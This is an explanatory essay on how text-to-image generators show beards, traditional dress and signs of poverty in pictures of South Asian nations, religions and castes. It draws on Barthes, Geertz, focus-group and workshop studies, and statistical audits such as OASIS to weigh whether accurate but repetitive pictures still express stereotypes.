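# When accurate AI images still stereotype: beards, clothing and signs of poverty in generated pictures of nations and religions

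## What a picture shows and what it suggests

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. When a prompt names a nation, a city or a religion ("a Pakistani man", "a street in Kampala"), the picture often shows beards, traditional dress, dusty roads or thatched huts. These things do exist in those places, but many people from there see the pictures as an outsider's idea of them. People disagree about whether such pictures are unfair and, if so, why.

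Suppose a user asks for pictures of men in Pakistan and gets four, each of a man with a beard. Any of the four men could be seen on a street in Lahore, but a Pakistani viewer might still object to the set. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar objection from a workshop in Pakistan, where a young man from South Punjab complained that "everyone has beards in these photos" when many Pakistanis have none. His complaint seems to be about the number of beards, but Qadri and colleagues interpret it as also being about their meaning, because the beards called up Western stereotypes of Pakistanis. A set of pictures could be open to one of these complaints and not the other.

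### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves open

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models. Their developers gather a very large number of captioned images from the web, add random noise to them, and train a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. Roughly speaking, the network learns which pictures tend to go with which words. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, using the user's prompt in place of a caption, until an image remains.

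The prompt determines very little of the picture. "A Pakistani man" specifies a nationality and a sex, but not the man's age, his clothes, whether he has a beard, or what is behind him. A written description can leave out the beard, but a portrait has to show his chin with or without one. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) note that text-to-image systems are designed to always return an image, even when the prompt contains unknown terms. They found that such prompts can lead Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to produce "default images", which closely resemble one another across unrelated requests. The same default images appeared repeatedly in their analysis of more than 750,000 images. "Pakistani" is hardly an unknown term, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that a model can fill in what a prompt leaves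 out with the same details every time.

Some of this filling-in is visible while it happens. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from the internal state of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through its 28 steps. Some questions were about things the prompt hadn't mentioned, such as what colour the letter would be for the prompt "capital letter a". The answer was dark green. The layout of the scene, the lighting and the viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair, textures and colours became much more readable by step 21. This fits the idea that the broad arrangement forms early and details such as a shirt or beard form later, although a detail that the language model could not read at step 6 may already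 have been there.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose calling these additions hallucinations, a word researchers already use for content that a language model produces from its prior tendencies rather than its input. Most tests of image generators check whether the picture contains what the user asked for. Kasaei and Rohban want tests of what else it contains, and they sort the extras into objects (a horse that always comes with a rider), relations (a man and a dog, with the dog on a leash) and attributes (a doctor who is consistently a man in a white coat, or a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white). They grant that such choices are plausible but object that they reduce diversity and impose one cultural template.

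Their formal definition, which counts any attribute the prompt does not imply as a hallucination, is broader than their examples. Taken literally, it covers every generated portrait, since a prompt for a Pakistani man implies neither a beard nor a clean-shaven face. The examples are about attributes that appear "consistently" or "always", so a white wedding cake is a problem only if no other kind ever appears.

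### Denotation and connotation

Repetition accounts for the complaint about numbers. The standard vocabulary for the complaint about meaning comes from the French critic Roland Barthes. His *Rhetoric of the Image* (1977) analyses a magazine advertisement for the pasta brand Panzani, which shows packets of pasta, a tin, a sachet, tomatoes, onions, peppers and a mushroom coming out of a half-open string bag against a red background.

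Barthes sets aside the words (the caption and the labels) and finds two messages in what remains. The first is literal and identifies the objects shown, such as a tomato or a bag. To understand it, a viewer needs to know little more than what a picture is and what a tomato is. The second is what the scene suggests. The half-open bag suggests that somebody has just come back from the market with fresh food to cook at home. The tomato, the pepper and the yellow, green and red of the poster together suggest Italy, or more exactly what Barthes calls "Italianicity", a condensed essence of everything that could be Italian, from spaghetti to painting.

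A picture's denotation is what it literally shows, and its connotation is what it suggests beyond that. A generated portrait may denote a man with a beard and connote that he is devout or backward. A cue is a visible detail from which viewers infer something about a group. Beards, garments and dirt roads can all be cues.

Connotation depends on what the viewer already knows. Barthes remarks that the knowledge behind "Italianicity" is specifically French and rests on familiarity with tourist stereotypes. An Italian, he thinks, would barely notice it in the tomato and the pepper. In the Pakistan workshop, however, the insider was the one who noticed. Barthes's account can explain this too, because he also holds that readings vary with a viewer's practical, national, cultural and aesthetic knowledge, and that one person can hold several kinds of knowledge at once. A Pakistani who has seen foreign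 portrayals of Pakistan knows what a beard stands for both abroad and at home, and can read the same picture either way.

Barthes also argues in the essay that the words around a picture steer the viewer towards some of its possible meanings and away from others, which he calls anchorage. With a generated picture, much of this steering comes from the prompt. When a picture of a bearded man is labelled "a Pakistani man", he becomes an example of Pakistani men instead of just somebody, and his beard starts to look like information about Pakistan.

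Barthes also contrasts photographs with drawings, in which somebody has visibly chosen what to put in and leave out. A photograph seems to record a scene mechanically, so its connotations seem to come from the world itself and not from whoever arranged the shot. In this way, he says, the literal image "naturalizes" the symbolic one. A generated picture in a photographic style seems just as innocent, with less justification, because no one stood in front of a camera.

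### Thin and thick description

Checking what a picture shows (its denotation) and judging what it suggests (its connotation) require different methods. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated the underlying distinction with a story about boys, one whose eyelid twitches and another who winks. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the story famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973).

Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is winking at a friend to signal a conspiracy. The two movements would look identical on camera. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A would-be parodist, unsure of his talent, rehearses alone at the mirror. All four make exactly the same movement, but each is doing something different.

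In each of these cases, Ryle's "thin description" is that a boy rapidly contracts his right eyelid. A "thick description" is an account of what the boy is doing, and to give one, the observer has to know the code that makes a contracted eyelid a signal in that group. Geertz insists that this code is public, not private to one boy's mind, so an outsider can learn it or get it wrong.

Qadri and colleagues apply the distinction to the testing of image generators. A thin evaluation checks what an image shows against facts about the physical world, such as whether a famous building has the right shape. A thick evaluation judges the image's social meaning together with people who know the setting. Qadri and colleagues want both kinds, and cite the anthropologist John Jackson, who considers thin description a necessary starting point but far from sufficient. They object that researchers keep using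 thin measures for questions that need thick evaluation.

The analogy is imperfect because it is far from clear that anybody means anything by the beard in a generated picture. Ryle's winker means something by his wink, and Barthes chose advertising because its meanings are undoubtedly intentional. The user did not ask for the beard, and it can appear without any engineer having put it there, so the picture is closer to the twitch. Yet Geertz notes that people whose twitch has been taken for a wink know how much the difference matters, and the mistake can have effects even though the boy intended nothing. It therefore seems best to treat the connotation of a generated image as what viewers who share a code take from it, without assuming a sender. Qadri and colleagues allow for this by counting the meaning that an image evokes in its viewers, which may differ from any meaning its maker had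 in mind.

### One picture and many

A single image is plausible if what it shows could occur in the place the prompt names. Set-level accuracy requires a detail to appear about as often across many images as it does in reality. A generator can produce four plausible pictures of bearded men and still have very poor set-level accuracy if its next four hundred pictures would also show bearded men.

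Four pictures are weak evidence of set-level inaccuracy, however. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the men in some country have beards. Four men drawn at random would all be bearded one time in sixteen. If the true share were 80 per cent, this would happen about 41 per cent of the time, but twenty men drawn at random would all be bearded only about once in 87 tries. Showing that a set is inaccurate therefore takes a fair number of images and a figure for the real population to compare them with. A viewer with only four pictures usually has neither, though he may well be right that the set is inaccurate.

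### Stereotypes and the outsider's gaze

A stereotype is a simplified belief about a group that people apply to its members in general. The belief can be true of most members, or even nearly all, and still be a stereotype, because it simplifies the group and people readily apply it to any member. Strictly speaking, a picture cannot be a stereotype, since it is not a belief, but it can express a stereotype, call one to mind, or make one seem better founded than it is.

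The outsider's gaze is a way of depicting a group that reflects how outsiders, usually more powerful ones, see it. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) uses the plural, "outsider gazes", for what South Asian participants found in generated images of their region. One is the view of the Western tourist, which has a long history in media portrayals of South Asia. Outsiders can also come from within the region, where participants spoke of a small layer of the dominant cultures being used to represent all of South Asia. Someone from a less powerful part of India may therefore see an outsider's gaze in a picture that looks like home to someone from another part.

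The term describes the depiction, not the person who requested it. In the later workshops, participants wrote the prompts themselves and still saw some of the results as a sign of how "they" see "us".

A stereotype and an outsider's gaze can each occur without the other, because people hold simplified beliefs about their own group and an outsider can depict a group with care. In the case of the four bearded men, the suspicion is that both are present and that the plausibility of each picture makes them harder to point out.

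Whether that suspicion is justified depends on what makes a depiction fair, and there are three views on this. The first is that a depiction is fair if its details are true to the place and appear about as often as they do in life. The second, which draws on Barthes's *Mythologies* and on the cultural theorists Stuart Hall and Edward Said, is that accurate details can still express a stereotype, because what a picture suggests does not follow from what it correctly shows. The third is that removing the cues also misrepresents the group, since some Pakistani men do wear beards and a generator that showed every Pakistani man clean-shaven would be inaccurate too.

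## How South Asian viewers read beards, clothing and signs of poverty

In two studies, Rida Qadri of Google Research and a different group of colleagues each time asked South Asians what they saw in generated pictures of their own countries. *AI's Regimes of Representation* describes focus groups with people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. For the later study, on thick evaluation, Qadri and colleagues held workshops in Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka. Participants in both studies often commented on particular pictures, so readers can separate what a picture showed from what the viewer inferred, and ask whose view the viewer thought it expressed.

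### The focus groups and the workshops

The focus groups had 36 participants: 15 from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures in the media. They then suggested prompts in a survey, and the researchers merged, reworded and tested these until they had 120. The researchers randomly assigned each prompt to two of four image generators of the time (DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion) and kept the first two pictures from each. Three weeks after the first session, each participant came back to review 16 to 20 pictures from four or five prompts. They wrote down what the generators had got right and done poorly, then discussed it as a group.

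The workshops had 37 participants: 11 from Pakistan, 11 from Sri Lanka and 15 from India. They too supplied the prompts, combining an identity with a landmark or an event, as in "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore". One of the researchers generated the pictures, and each participant commented alone on whether the pictures from their own prompts were a good representation. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met for about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and by video in India, to discuss the pictures, try rewording prompts themselves and talk about the results. Qadri and colleagues do not name the generator.

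One advantage of the workshops is that participants gave their first opinions before anyone else in the group could influence them. People in the focus groups saw the pictures after a session on media portrayals, so they may already have been looking for stereotypes.

The researchers also influenced what the focus groups saw by avoiding prompts that failed for reasons unrelated to culture. For example, they used "People spending their day in Lahore" because "A day in Lahore" might have produced pictures of daylight. This was sensible, but they did not vary the wording systematically, so nobody can tell from the focus groups which words in a prompt led to the dust or the prayer caps.

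Both samples were small, and both teams looked for people with varied and detailed knowledge of a culture rather than a representative sample of a population. The focus-group participants had to speak English, and the researchers found them mainly through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts. Seventeen of the 36 were academic researchers, and nine more worked in fields such as museum curation and the arts. *AI's Regimes of Representation* acknowledges that the participants may have come largely from the urban upper class. Local partners helped the workshops recruit a wider range of people. The Pakistani group included speakers of Balti, Burushaski, Balochi and Saraiki as well as Urdu and Punjabi. But 30 of the 37 workshop participants were under 35, and young people may be quicker than older people to find a picture old-fashioned.

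Neither study counts how many participants shared a reading, and much of the evidence comes from a few participants. The young man from South Punjab who complained about the beards (PK-11 in the study) also said that a picture looked like "Pakistan from the 70s" and "I don't know what they think of us". The studies are therefore good evidence that some well-informed viewers read the pictures in these ways, but weak evidence of how common the readings are. Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise to other places, but viewers elsewhere have also objected to generated pictures. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan participants classified 60 per cent of the images as demeaning.

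### Five kinds of complaint

Qadri and colleagues sorted the workshop participants' comments into five dimensions. *Incorrectness* is the wrong depiction of something that has one known form. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure, and anyone could confirm the error with a photograph. *Missingness* is the absence of things that viewers expect. One Sri Lankan participant noticed that the pictures never showed beaches, although the country is an island, and never showed post offices or railway stations.

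*Specificity* means showing the right variety of a thing. A woman from Assam, in north-east India, recognised the saris in some pictures as Marathi, a style from western India that she associated with "mainstream" India. *Coherence* means that the parts of a picture belong together. A Pakistani woman said she had never seen women wear jewellery at the Press Club, where they go to protest, but the women in the picture looked as if they had come for a picnic. A picture that mixes periods is also incoherent. *Connotation* is what a picture suggests, and the beards are the main example.

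Some of these complaints are much easier to check than others. Anyone can compare a tower's shape with a photograph, but only someone who knows the Press Club can tell that the jewellery is out of place. A misshapen tower is also visible in a single picture, while missingness normally shows only across a set, because no single street scene has to include a beach. Viewers can object to the same detail on several grounds, and some of the published examples don't fit well under the researchers' headings.

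### Beards

PK-11 backed up his complaint that everyone in the pictures had a beard by pointing out a man in the room without one, and added that "even my beard is so small". He doesn't mention religion, extremism or the West in the quoted remarks. The link with Western stereotypes comes from Qadri and colleagues' account of the discussion, in which participants also worried about promoting a narrow idea of the culture. The researchers heard the whole conversation and may well be right, but the remark they quote as their example of connotation is, on its face, mostly a complaint about how often beards appeared.

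The strength of the complaint depends on how many Pakistani men have beards. In neighbouring India, a 2019–2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 64 per cent of Muslim men had one. If the share in Pakistan were the same, four men chosen at random would all be bearded about one time in six, and eight men about one time in 36. The complaint is therefore much stronger if he meant the results of several people's prompts, which seems likely because each of the eleven people in the group had brought their own.

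PK-11 may also have been objecting to the kind of beard. A survey that records only whether a man has a beard doesn't distinguish close-cropped stubble from a beard that reaches his chest, but viewers are likely to see only the long one as a sign of strict religious observance. A generator could therefore show the right proportion of bearded men and still give the impression he disliked if it drew mostly long beards. His aside about his own small beard hints at this objection, although he did not develop it.

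### Clothing

The clearest complaint about men's clothes came from a Pakistani focus group participant, who noted that all the men in the pictures for "Political protest in Pakistan" wore shalwar kameez (a long tunic over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps. "Literally no person is wearing Western attire", the participant said, although many Pakistani men wear it.

*AI's Regimes of Representation* treats these clothes as religious dress and places the remark under a trope it calls "Muslim lives as one-dimensional". That label fits the prayer caps better than the shalwar kameez, which is everyday dress in Pakistan for people of any religion. A crowd in which nobody wears a shirt and jeans looks traditional, but the caps make a political protest look like a religious one. Another Pakistani participant said that media depictions of Muslim life always include a mosque, as if Muslims "only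 worship all day".

Those who made this complaint were thinking of Western media, which they said had portrayed Pakistan as a terrorist nation and Islam as fundamentalist since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two of them described awkward social moments abroad that they attributed to such portrayals.

For women, the corresponding cue is the headscarf. Three Pakistani participants commented on how constantly veils and headscarves appeared on Muslim women, and one of them connected this with the idea that such women are only ever "conservative". Participants accepted headscarves in pictures of religious subjects such as Eid, the Muslim festival, but objected to seeing them in every picture. *AI's Regimes of Representation* gives as its example a set of Stable Diffusion pictures for "A Family Celebrating Eid". This is a weak example by the participants' own standard, except that even the young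 girls in it have their heads covered.

The frequency argument also works less well for headscarves than for beards. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports from the same Pew survey that 89 per cent of Muslim women in India cover their heads outside the home. If Pakistan is similar, street scenes in which nearly every woman covers her head would be close to the truth. A Pakistani viewer could still object, but the objection would have to be about what the scarves suggest rather than how many there are.

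Prayer caps are harder to judge. Pew found that 84 per cent of Muslim men in India say they wear a skullcap, but the figure does not measure how many would wear one at a demonstration, and some men may wear theirs only to pray. What people wear depends on the occasion as well as the country. In the workshops, a young Pakistani woman said that one sees women in traditional clothes in the bazaar, so she did not expect a generated picture to show a crop top there, "even though that is very me". An Indian woman said she would wear the clothes in another picture in her village but not in the city.

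How people read a headscarf depends on place as well as occasion. A woman from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said that what counts as diversity in the rest of India or in the "First World" can be monotonous in her own region. A woman in a hijab may add variety to pictures of London, but people already expect to see her in pictures of Kashmiri women. The participant also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim.

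Saris drew at least two separate complaints. Bangladeshi participants in the focus groups thought the patterns and styling of the saris looked Indian rather than Bangladeshi. They saw India as the dominant voice, and one person commented anonymously in the same study that "India should not stand in for all of South Asia". In the workshops, an Indian participant associated pictures of women in saris with "a typical traditional thinking about the Indian women since long ancient times". The participant did not say whose thinking this was, but the complaint is that the pictures make Indian women look old-fashioned.

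Another participant, a woman in her late forties or early fifties from the Indian side of Punjab, objected similarly to covered heads. She said her mother and grandmother used to cover theirs, but she no longer saw any village women do so. Qadri and colleagues accept this as an example of a picture that was once correct but is now outdated. That is doubtful, because 86 per cent of Sikh women in India told Pew that they cover their heads outside the home, and most Indian Sikhs live in Punjab. She may have had a particular style of covering in mind, or the women she knows may be unusual. Either way, she can say with authority that a covered head looks to her like her grandmother's generation, but like other insiders, she is a much less reliable source on how common the practice is.

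Asking for a particular garment can also change other parts of a picture. In *Unmasking AI*, Anmol Irfan's article for the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, a user named Akanksha Singh describes making pictures of herself with AI tools. When she asked for a sari, her skin came out darker than in the photographs she had supplied, and when she asked for an office, it came out lighter. This is one person's recollection, and she had no images to show because she chose not to regenerate them for privacy reasons. But if her experience is typical, skin tone as well as clothing in such pictures suggests who is traditional and who is modern.

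Newer generators still put people in traditional dress. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found it in 28.4 per cent of 2,060 pictures of people doing everyday things, and in several of these the clothes were impractical for the activity.

### Poverty

Qadri and colleagues state that workshop participants saw connotations of poverty in particular objects, but their example is the remark about saris and traditional thinking. A sari can be old-fashioned without being a sign of poverty, and some are expensive. The focus groups provide much better evidence on poverty, because participants talked about it directly.

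Peshawar, an old city in north-western Pakistan, is the best-known case. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", a Pakistani participant would have liked to see the markets, the old frescoes, and the woodwork from before independence, but said, "What I received was a dusty street with a few rickshaws." *AI's Regimes of Representation* describes the same pictures as showing "markers of poverty". In the quoted words, though, the participant doesn't mention poverty and talks mainly about what the pictures left out. In the terms of the later study, this is missingness at least as much as connotation. The participant might have had little objection to the dust if the pictures had also shown, for example, a fine carved balcony.

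An Indian participant who reviewed "A photo of daily life in Mumbai" felt that the pictures reduced the city to "congested spaces and poverty". Mumbai has both, but "reduced", the researchers' word in their summary, means the participant objected that the pictures showed nothing else about the city. Akanksha Singh had the same reaction when she asked for a picture of herself at an Indian hill station. She expected something like the green slopes of Darjeeling and got a crumbling building. Such buildings exist, she told Irfan, "but they're not the only representation" of a hill station.

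Other participants thought the pictures looked outdated more than poor. One said that the pictures of Pakistani markets showed only "old school open markets" and left out the upscale ones, and another felt as if they were looking at pictures from fifty years ago. The researchers thought that their participants came mainly from the upper class and from cities, so these comments could reflect the embarrassment of well-off viewers as much as national embarrassment. People who shop in upscale markets will notice when these are missing, while a trader in an open market might be pleased to see one. Pakistani participants in the workshops argued over how "clean" they wanted such pictures to be.

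Two other cases are harder to explain as embarrassment. An Indian participant objected that generated pictures made the Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, look dirty, when their villages and homes are "really clean and beautiful, even if there is poverty". The participant accepted that the villages are poor but rejected the inference that poor people are dirty. The study does not mention whether the participant is Adivasi, which would affect how much weight to give the description of the homes. Another participant compared such pictures to images for a government advertising campaign, and so was thinking of an Indian source rather than a Western one.

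The second case is about Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy and whom other castes have long treated as untouchable. The participant who commented on these pictures, a Dalit academic, said that Indian media associate Dalits with dirt and with "undesirable" work near sewers and toilets. She saw the same suggestion of dirt and hardship in the pictures generated for the prompt "Daily life of a Dalit person", and none of the dances, songs or acts of resistance that are also part of Dalit life. She rejected "abject poverty... as the only marker of Dalit life", though she did not deny the poverty.

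She also commented on pictures the researchers had generated with the prompt "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house", after the Hindu festival of lights. She found that they showed an upper-caste Diwali, with nothing specific to how Dalits celebrate it. Across the two sets, people were recognizably Dalit only when they were shown suffering, a pattern that a viewer who saw just one set could easily miss.

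Of all the poverty readings, this one has the best support from later work. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) examined 800 Stable Diffusion pictures made from labels for oppressed castes, and none showed a person with visible signs of affluence. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in December 2025. The prompts identified people only by name, without mentioning caste, though Indians associate some of the names with a high or low caste. When the researchers asked for a person "in a locality", one upper-caste name produced a smiling figure in clean clothes on a clean street. A lower-caste name produced a street cleaner in worn clothes, holding a broom on a dirty street, although the prompt hadn't specified an occupation. The researchers interpreted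 the pictures themselves, drawing partly on their experience of growing up in India, and they present chosen examples from 1,536 images without counting how often each pattern occurs. Still, they noticed much the same things as the Dalit academic had, in pictures from a different generator.

### Who "they" are

PK-11 made his remark about what "they" think of "us" because the absence of women bothered him: "In none of the pictures we see women." He inferred that "they" imagine Pakistanis as living in the nineteenth century, but he did not say who "they" were. He could have meant the engineers, the company, people in the West, or whoever took the photographs that the generator learned from.

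Focus group participants differed on whose view the pictures reflected. An Indian participant compared them to "tourist's photos", and a Pakistani participant suspected that the training images had led to a "Western vision of the East". Another, looking at the dark, ill-defined bodies in a set of generated paintings, was reminded of the first century of photography, when equipment and techniques favoured white skin. Bangladeshi participants saw an Indian view, and the Dalit academic saw an upper-caste one. The same generator can therefore seem to reflect different groups' views, depending on who has misrepresented the viewer before.

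Personal experience probably explains much of this. An Indian participant said that people she meets abroad frequently ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A viewer who has answered that question many times will recognise the same assumption in a generated picture of a crowded lane, where a viewer who has never left Mumbai may just see a lane. On this account, viewers sense an outsider's perspective because the cue reminds them of earlier portrayals.

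Neither study tested whether viewers' reactions depend on who they think made the picture. A simple test would show two groups the same picture of a dusty street, telling one group that an AI model generated it and giving the other the name of a photographer from Peshawar. If the second group saw affection or nostalgia where the first saw contempt, the suggestion of an outsider's view would depend heavily on where viewers think the picture comes from. If both groups took offence, the details in the picture would be the main cause.

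### Whether outsiders miss these meanings

Participants in both studies thought that people from elsewhere would be poor judges of the pictures. In the workshops, they argued that outsiders might overlook a harmful stereotype because they would mistake it for an accurate portrayal. This worry is plausible, since a person whose idea of Pakistan comes from news footage has no reason to be surprised by a fourth picture of a bearded man. PK-11 said that he would likewise bring his existing bias to evaluating pictures of Africa.

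But neither study showed the pictures to outsiders and compared their answers, so this is testimony about what outsiders would do. The closest comparison is within the Indian focus groups. *AI's Regimes of Representation* reports that participants from an oppressed caste described the tropes about Dalits in depth, while others did not. This fits the claim if upper-caste Indians are treated as the outsiders, but there are other possible explanations. Each person reviewed only four or five prompts, so the others may not have seen the Dalit pictures. They may also have noticed the tropes and not mentioned them.

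If the claim is right, nationality is a poor guide to who counts as an insider. Pakistani workshop participants learned from each other that people in Skardu, in the mountainous north, celebrate the spring festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. A participant from Punjab had never heard of anyone in Lahore or Karachi celebrating it at all. She would have been little better than a foreigner at spotting a mistake in a picture of Nauroz in Skardu.

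Some insiders also had trouble explaining why a picture was wrong, and could tell the researchers only that "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Qadri and colleagues conclude that people cannot always put this kind of knowledge into a scoring guide. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless tried to write some of it down. In hour-long online workshops, they asked residents of two south Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, how pictures should and should not show objects such as the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala. They turned the answers into rubrics and had an AI model apply them to new pictures, but found several limitations in the model's judgments.

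This kind of rubric should work best for specificity, since a resident of Kerala can describe the colours of a Kasavu saree to someone who has never seen one. Connotation is harder to write down. PK-11 had a beard himself, and a rule that lowered a picture's score for a beard or a dusty street would penalise many accurate pictures.

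## The view that a depiction is fair when it matches the facts

On the first view, whether a picture of a Pakistani man is fair depends on what Pakistani men look like, not on how anyone feels about the picture. If six in ten Pakistani men have beards, about six in ten generated pictures should show one. A generator that shows many more or many fewer misrepresents them.

### The case for counting

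People who disagree about whether a beard makes a man look backward can still count the beards in a hundred pictures and compare the result with a survey, and they will get the same answer whether they live in Lahore or London. Checking matters because people can be badly wrong about how common things are, even in their own country. Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021), in *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, asked just over 600 adults to estimate 25 figures for Great Britain. The estimates for car ownership and vegetarianism were reasonably accurate, but participants seriously overestimated the numbers of gay people, Muslims and people born abroad. A viewer who thinks a set of pictures shows too few Muslims may therefore be overestimating how many Muslims there are.

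*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) gives further reasons not to rely on human raters. They are expensive, and their judgments may vary with their politics.

A developer can also act on a number. A finding that beards appear in 95 per cent of pictures when the survey figure is 60 gives a clearer target than the complaint that pictures are "too Western". Several research groups now audit generators in this way, which lets engineers see which prompts go wrong and by how much. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares faces from eight generators with estimates for the world's population. Three of the generators drew White faces more than 80 per cent of the time, although the real share is around 11 per cent. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses US census data and prompts that mention a surname, a job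 or a place instead of a race. In its tests, Google's Imagen-4 Fast underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their real share was above 5 per cent.

Matching the facts is a different standard from the one in many earlier measures, which counted a set of pictures as unbiased if half had some attribute and half did not. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that an unbiased generator would then have to show half of the Iranians it depicts in turbans, when by their figures only 0.2 per cent of Iranians wear one.

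### Why the view needs sets of pictures

The view works better as a standard for a whole set of pictures than for each picture separately. Suppose 60 per cent of the men in a country have beards. If each picture only has to be plausible, a set in which every man has a beard still passes. If each picture has to show what is typical, every man must have a beard, which makes the set as a whole less accurate.

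Suppose that 60 per cent of the men in some country have beards, and that a generator draws beards on 95 per cent of the men it depicts from that country, an excess of 35 percentage points. If a user asks for a grid of four pictures, each showing one man, all four would have beards 13 per cent of the time at the true rate (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and 81 per cent of the time at the generator's rate.

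This generator is therefore about six times as likely as an accurate one to produce an all-bearded grid, but such a grid is only weak evidence of bias. A generator with a far smaller bias, drawing beards 75 per cent of the time, would also produce one nearly a third of the time, so a single grid isn't enough to tell how large the bias is. People are also more likely to remember and share the grids that annoyed them.

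Five grids are much better evidence. An accurate generator would give all twenty men beards about once in 27,000 tries, while this one would do so more than one time in three. Over ten grids, an accurate generator would produce about 24 bearded men out of 40 on average, and this one about 38.

### How OASIS measures stereotypes

OASIS is a set of tools that Dehdashtian and colleagues built to make this comparison automatically. They start from the idea that a stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, and they interpret "generalised" statistically, as going beyond the real frequency. The score for an attribute, such as a beard, is:

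stereotype score = max(0, share of generated pictures with the attribute − share of the real group with it)

If the generator shows the attribute less often than it occurs in reality, the score is zero. Dehdashtian and colleagues want this because they think stereotypes have a direction. A generator that drew mostly female doctors would be biased, but it would not be repeating the stereotype that doctors are men. The researchers count a set of images as containing a stereotype when the score reaches a chosen margin.

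To calculate the scores, they first generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three generators, using prompts like "A photo of an Iranian person". They then asked ChatGPT for at least 15 possible stereotypes to look for in pictures of each nationality, with one sentence describing the presence of each attribute and another describing its absence. For each picture and attribute, CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, picked the sentence that fit better. They took the real frequencies from official data and online statistics where available.

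The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Nationality and attribute | Real-world figure used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian: man | 50 | 98 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian: beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| Iranian: turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69 | 38.2 |
| Indian: man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian: turban | 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mexican: moustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 |
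| Mexican: sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 |

The scores for Iranian beards were 62.6, 65.7 and 49.5 points. The two newer generators, both from 2024, generally had lower scores than Stable Diffusion 2, though FLUX.1 drew even more moustaches on Mexicans. Some familiar cues were not exaggerated. Turbans on Indians, for example, appeared about as often as they should, or less often.

The beard scores partly reflect a shortage of women in the pictures. The 34 per cent is a share of all Iranians, so if only men have beards, it corresponds to about 68 per cent of Iranian men. FLUX.1 drew men in 83.6 per cent of its pictures and beards in 83.5 per cent, so practically every man it drew had one. If it had drawn equal numbers of men and women and still put a beard on every man, its score would have been about 16 instead of 49.5. The rest of the excess comes from drawing too few women. PK-11,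 the young man in the Pakistan workshop who complained about the beards, also complained that the pictures had no women in them, which is largely the same problem in a count like this one.

CLIP also makes mistakes. On a large collection of celebrity photographs, it correctly judged whether someone had a beard 83 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for sex. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain an excess of 50 points or more, although CLIP could be less accurate on generated images of Iranians than on photographs of celebrities.

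A set of images can have the right proportions and still be monotonous, for example if the generator repeats the same bearded man and the same clean-shaven one. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore added a second score for variety. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the main differences among the pictures align with the direction from "no beard" to "beard". FLUX.1 showed more variety in hats and turbans than in beards and moustaches. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to show little variety for all three nationalities, even for attributes where its stereotype score had improved.

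The other two tools are used to trace where the stereotypes come from. One searches for phrases that fit a cluster of similar pictures, and for a cluster of Iranians it produced phrases containing "Imam" and "Sheikh". The other follows an attribute through the steps of generation. In one FLUX.1 picture of an Iranian, the beard and apparent age formed within the first three steps. When the researchers estimated the finished picture from the first step alone, the estimate showed a bearded man in a turban, even when the finished picture had neither. On the fact-matching view, this starting point is harmless as long as the finished pictures have the right proportions.

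However, a developer who wants to correct the proportions has to make many separate corrections. Men made up 78 per cent of the doctors in Stable Diffusion 3's images, down from 93 per cent in Stable Diffusion 2's, and Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers had balanced the training data after criticism. But when the prompt was for an Iranian doctor, 100 per cent of the doctors were men.

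### The dispute over whether stereotypes are accurate

Under the OASIS definition, an accurate set of pictures cannot contain a stereotype. Some psychologists define the word more neutrally. In *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) define a stereotype as any belief about a group and its members, and say that only research can show whether it is accurate. Researchers have to find out what people believe and compare it with a criterion such as census data. OASIS does much the same with pictures instead of beliefs.

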